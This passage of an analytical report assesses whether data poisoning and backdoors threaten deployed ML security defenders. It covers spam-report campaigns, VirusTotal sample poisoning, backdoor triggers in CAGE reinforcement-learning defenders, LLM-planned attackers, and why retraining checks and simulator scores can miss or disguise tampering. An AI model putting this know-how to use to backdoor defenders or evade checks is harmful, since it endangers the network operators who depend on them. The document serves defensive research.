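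But good policies often disagree too. Han and colleagues' two unpoisoned defenders each isolated four nodes and saved almost the same number of machines, but only two of the four nodes were the same. An alarm that went off at every disagreement would go off constantly. With 145 possible actions in CAGE, three policies may often choose three different ones, leaving no majority to follow. The operator could simulate each proposed action and raise an alarm only if one has much worse consequences than the others, but this requires a good simulator and an accurate estimate of what the intruder has already reached.

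Three policies also take about three times as much computing to train and run as one, and they have to be independent. If all three suppliers used the same poisoned library or malicious training opponent, the policies could all fail when the trigger appears.

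## Whether the attackers' assumptions hold outside simulations

Most of the experiments described so far grant the attacker some kind of access and measure what follows. To conclude that defenders in use today are at risk, one has to accept five claims:

1. These defenders learn from data that an attacker can influence.
2. The attacker can influence enough of it to change what they learn.
3. The change survives the operator's tests and later retraining.
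4. Nobody notices in time.
5. Poisoning serves the attacker better than other ways of getting past the defender.

The argument holds only if all five assumptions are true. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true for a given product, the argument would have about a 33 per cent chance of holding. The chances vary widely between kinds of defender.

### What deployed defenders learn from

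| Defender | How it learns in use | What an outsider can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Retraining on users' reports | Messages and labels |
| Malware classifier | Periodic retraining on shared files | Files, and sometimes labels |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | Usually frozen after training in a simulator | Only opponents, software or policies that the operator installs |
| Language-model assistant | Fixed parameters, sometimes with changing notes | Log entries, e-mails and web pages |

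Spam filters fit the argument best. A Google spokesperson told the Daily Dot that Gmail relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback", so anyone with an account can supply labels. The statement does not include how often Google retrains the filter or how much a single report affects it.

Someone who uploads malware samples may also be able to influence their labels. Antivirus products flag a harmless test string, EICAR, so that customers can check that the product is running. An attacker who inserts this string into a harmless program can get the whole program labelled malicious. A model trained on such labels then learns to associate the rest of the file with malware.

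The attackers' assumptions fit reinforcement-learning agents worst, because these agents may not be in use at all. Rice, Park and Kwasinski say in their November 2026 audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, that they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Companies instead automate responses with playbooks, written rules that isolate or rebuild a machine when a particular alert fires. A playbook can't be poisoned through training data, but an attacker could still poison the detector that triggers it, and the playbook would then take healthy machines offline without anyone approving it.

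Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) write in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* that companies are increasingly adopting response systems that use AI. This is compatible with the audit, since a product can use machine learning to detect threats and still respond by script. An "AI-enabled" label is therefore not evidence that a product learns its responses.

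### How much of the data an attacker can influence

The best evidence that criminals try to poison a deployed defender comes from Gmail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes advanced spam groups that reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein doesn't say whether the filter let more spam through as a result, or how many false reports the groups sent. The campaigns show that spammers have the motive and can organise the reports, but not that the attack works. The groups may have tried again because earlier attempts succeeded, or because they lost little when an attempt failed.

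Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional one. Suppose a group has 1,000 accounts and each reports 1,000 messages, for a million false labels. If the filter counts only ten reports per account, 10,000 labels remain, and the group would need 100,000 accounts to get back to a million. The cost of the attack then depends on the price of accounts. He notes that limits on accounts and internet addresses have already created a busy black market in both.

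Attackers can also use feedback against other people. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. They targeted an app store, not a cyber defender, but a company could use the same method to get a rival's mail labelled as spam.

The other well-known case involves VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus products and shares the results with the security industry. MITRE, an American research organisation, lists the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee were investigating samples from one ransomware family. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, all the samples had the same compile time, and someone had made them from one original with metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some of the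 variants would not run but were still classified as ransomware.

A version of the case text credited to Christiaan Beek of McAfee, *added VirusTotal case-study*, reports that most of the files would not run, that several vendors still started to classify them as part of the family, and that the files poisoned the data used to train models. It does not compare any model before and after the reported poisoning.

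The vendors' verdicts are weak evidence of poisoning. The variants shared 74 to 98 per cent of their code, so a detector that already recognised the original might well have flagged them without learning anything new. If vendors did train on the broken files, their models may have become more likely to flag harmless code that resembled those files. The published accounts don't identify who uploaded the files or why, and the uploader could have been trying out a tool.

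Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) and found that all the main types of attack could apply to systems in use, but that research often gives the attacker information that is seldom available in practice. The attacker in the CAGE 2 backdoor experiments, who rewrites stored episodes throughout training, is an extreme example, while the spammer who clicks "not spam" needs no special access.

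### Whether the damage survives testing and retraining

Bursztein recommends two checks before a retrained classifier goes into service. The operator can run both the new and old versions on the same traffic and compare their outputs. The operator can also require the new version to correctly classify a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of known attacks and normal content.

Comparing an update with the previous version can miss a gradual attack such as Boiling Frog. If an operator rejects any update that changes more than 1 per cent of verdicts, an attacker who changes 0.5 per cent a week passes every time and may have changed 10 per cent after 20 weeks. The golden dataset stays the same, so it can reveal the accumulated change if it contains the kind of case the attacker is targeting. It won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger.

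Retraining can also remove poison without anyone looking for it. If a filter trains only on the last 90 days of reports, a campaign's false labels are gone 90 days after it ends, so the spammers have to keep sending new ones. In a filter that trains on its full history, the false labels stay in the training data, but each one counts for less as genuine labels accumulate.

The operator of a reinforcement-learning defender would usually judge a retrained policy by its score in a simulator. The audit of CAGE Challenge 4 casts doubt on how much the operator can learn from such a score.

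### What a CAGE 4 score measures

CAGE Challenge 4 has five defending agents that work as a team, episodes of 500 steps and a larger network than the second challenge. Rice and colleagues tested KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders with published code and parameters that other researchers use for comparison. KEEP represents the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert divides the work between a master policy and several specialised ones.

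Both defenders choose their actions partly at random, so the same policy gets a different score each time. For KEEP, these random choices and their consequences accounted for 88.9 per cent of the variation between episodes. Two runs of the same policy on the same 100 scenarios differed by as much as 14.9 points on average.

Retraining made a much bigger difference. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's training program and trained three policies with the same settings but different random seeds. They averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, while the published KEEP averaged −191.34. An operator who discards a suspect policy, trains another and gets −317 cannot tell from the score alone whether the training software poisoned the new policy too or the run was unlucky. An experimenter who compares one poisoned policy with one clean policy has the same problem, because a difference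 of 100 points could easily arise without an attack.

The score also includes a penalty that has little to do with security. In this simulator, a Restore keeps the agent busy for five steps. While an agent is busy, the simulator discards any command sent to it without reporting an error, but deducts a point for each discarded Restore. The challenge's published reward tables omit this deduction. Both defenders normally avoid it by checking whether an agent is busy.

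When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL, the defender's score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, even though every action that took effect on the network was the same in all 100 episodes. An attacker who disabled the check would therefore appear to have roughly doubled the defender's losses without helping an intruder.

The one-point deduction for each Restore can also hide damage. These deductions make up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's loss against the standard intruder. If an attacker teaches KEEP to skip ten necessary Restores per episode, KEEP loses ten fewer points in deductions, which offsets the first ten points of harm that the intruder does on those machines.

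The way an operator runs the policy also affects its score. KEEP scored −187.32 when it sampled actions from its learned probabilities and −552.22 when it always took the most probable action. An operator who preferred the more predictable setting could mistake the lower score for sabotage.

The backdoor experiments in CAGE 2 are less exposed to these problems. Actions there finish in one step, so the simulator has no busy agents to penalise. Rathbun and colleagues also measured how often the trigger made the defender take the attacker's chosen action, a rate that doesn't depend on the reward. But this rate doesn't measure harm, and estimating harm requires a trustworthy score.

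*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) examines whether agents trained in one simulator work in another. Rice and colleagues point out that this question makes sense only if a score means the same thing in both simulators. Moving a policy from a simulator to a real network could disable a backdoor if the real sensors represent the trigger differently. It could also help hide one, because an operator who expects the policy to do worse outside the simulator could attribute its failures to the move.

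### Whether anyone notices

Google noticed the Gmail campaigns. McAfee's researchers noticed the VirusTotal samples, partly because every file had the same compile time. These cases cannot show how often poisoning goes undetected, since an undetected attack would not appear in any catalogue.

Some evidence suggests that organisations would struggle to notice poisoning. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviews are six years old, and a lack of tools does not mean that any of the organisations had been attacked.

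In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on securing AI data. *AI Data Security* lists maliciously modified data as one of three main risks, along with the data supply chain and gradual changes in the data that no attacker causes. Its recommendations include recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. Signatures would not stop the Gmail campaigns, though, because real accounts sent the false reports and nobody altered them afterwards.

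Published research is far from the record-keeping that the guidance recommends, and the KEEP defender is an example. Rice and colleagues found that its training program never sets the random seeds of the processes that run the episodes, so nobody can repeat a training run exactly. The program also builds a smaller network than the published one, with 459,783 parameters instead of 476,167 in the part that chooses actions. Nothing in the repository links the published parameters to a particular run. There is no sign that anyone tampered with them, but an outsider could not rule out tampering by training the policy again.

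The simulator's own records would not be enough to identify a poisoned defender either. The standard evaluation file omits the reward at each step and the true state of the network, and it lists every discarded command as Sleep. An investigator looking for a backdoor that makes the defender choose Sleep could find hundreds of Sleep entries that were only discarded commands.

### Whether an intruder needs to poison anything

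An intruder has no reason to poison a defender they can already beat, even if the poisoning would work and stay hidden. Recent experiments support this objection, which is the most serious one to the argument.

Masukawa and colleagues trained their attacker, Trident, separately against each defender. One language model summarises the logs of earlier attacks, a second plans a strategy, and a third turns the plan into a program that runs against the real defender. Training changes only the planner, a small model with 7 billion parameters, using a score based on the program's results. The table shows the average scores of four unpoisoned CAGE 4 defenders against the standard scripted intruder, Trident with an untrained planner, and Trident with a trained planner.

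| Defender | Standard intruder | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based (KEEP, retrained) | −202.34 | −498.74 | −2,083.68 |
| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −598.09 | −849.85 |
| H-MARL, other version | −940.87 | −1,701.01 | −2,241.72 |
| Independent agents | −171.09 | −435.84 | −1,716.73 |

The untrained planner did considerable damage, though its figures exclude programs that failed to run, while the trained planner's include them. In a different simulator, CyberWheel, the trained planner learned to give up on a machine after repeated failures, in case it was a decoy. The trained planner reduced the CyberWheel defender's reward from 4,574.59 to 35.70. An ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker reduced it slightly further, to −66.35, so the language models were not essential.

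An intruder may not need to train anything. For the audit, Rice and colleagues hand-coded an intruder called Wrecker, which takes full control of machines faster than the standard intruder and then spends most of its time disrupting them. Against Wrecker, KEEP scored −1,115.65 and H-MARL scored −842.76. H-MARL's score is almost as bad as its score against Trident, though the comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different test set-ups.

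The audit's figures imply that the network could be defended, since a simple rule that always knew the intruder's position would have lost only about 275 points to Wrecker. The learned defenders did badly because they lacked that knowledge or made poor use of what they had.

*The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's project at the University of Edinburgh, reports a similar result in CAGE Challenge 2. Meijer trained a PPO defender for 4 million steps and then froze it. The attacker first trained for 600,000 steps against a defender that only watched, because it could not learn to attack at all when starting against one that fought back. It then trained for 2 million steps against the frozen PPO defender. The attacker never saw this defender's parameters and could not alter what the defender observed, so it had to mislead the defender through ordinary attacks.

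| Intruder | Took over the operational server | Defender prevented disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meander | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | 99.7% | 59.4% |

One of the attacker's tricks was to attack a user machine again after reaching the enterprise servers. The defender restored the user machine in response, which gave the attacker another step to advance from the server it still held. When Meijer extended episodes from 100 steps to 150, the defender prevented disruption in only 49.4 per cent of them.

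Meijer tested only one defender, and it was not a strong one: it would have placed close to 12th in the original competition, although she trained it for a harder version of the task that included legitimate users. She also raised the penalty for Restore from 1 point to 5, which may have made the defender slower to use its most effective response. The winning entries might have resisted the attacks better.

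A more general weakness of this evidence is that the attackers practised for two million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 100 steps each. No company would let an intruder attack its network that many times, so a real intruder would need a copy of the defender to practise on. Meijer suggests that a customer could buy such a system and install it directly, in which case an intruder could buy it too. For an intruder without a copy, Wrecker is the more realistic model because it follows a fixed plan. Shaikh and colleagues report that language models working alone failed to sustain multi-stage attacks against H-MARL, but the models they tested had at most 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

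### What poisoning offers instead

Poisoning can still give an intruder things that evasion cannot, such as control over a particular action. Meijer's attacker took over the operational server in nearly every episode but disrupted it in only 40.6 per cent, because the defender often restored the server at the last moment. A backdoor that made the defender sleep for that one step would have prevented the restoration. The two methods can therefore work together, and a strong evasion attack may make a small backdoor more useful.

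An attacker can also prepare before the intrusion begins. But if the operator has since updated the policy, an intruder who relies on a practised plan has to improvise on a live network. A poisoned training library like TrojanentRL's could carry the backdoor into each new policy.

Being able to reuse a backdoor against many targets gives poisoning an advantage mainly when customers train their own policies with the same contaminated software, since each policy then has different weaknesses but the same backdoor. If a vendor instead sells the same frozen policy to 100 customers, a plan that beats one copy without poisoning should work about as well against the others.

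The value of a backdoor to an attacker depends on the number of targets. Suppose evasion succeeds 41 per cent of the time, as in Meijer's tests, and a backdoor would raise that to 90 per cent, a gain of 0.49 successful attacks per target on average. The backdoor would be worthwhile against a single target only if it cost less than about half the value of a successful attack, but against 100 targets it could cost up to 49 times that value. Compromising a software supplier is expensive, so it makes more sense for a patient group with many targets than for a criminal with one.

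The comparison is different for detectors because attackers can already pay for help evading them. Bursztein describes underground services that test malware against all the main antivirus products, and others that disguise a file and guarantee that no product will detect it. A malware author who can buy such a guarantee has little reason to spend months corrupting a training set. But spammers need a filter to keep letting through millions of messages, which may be why the clearest known poisoning campaigns came from them.
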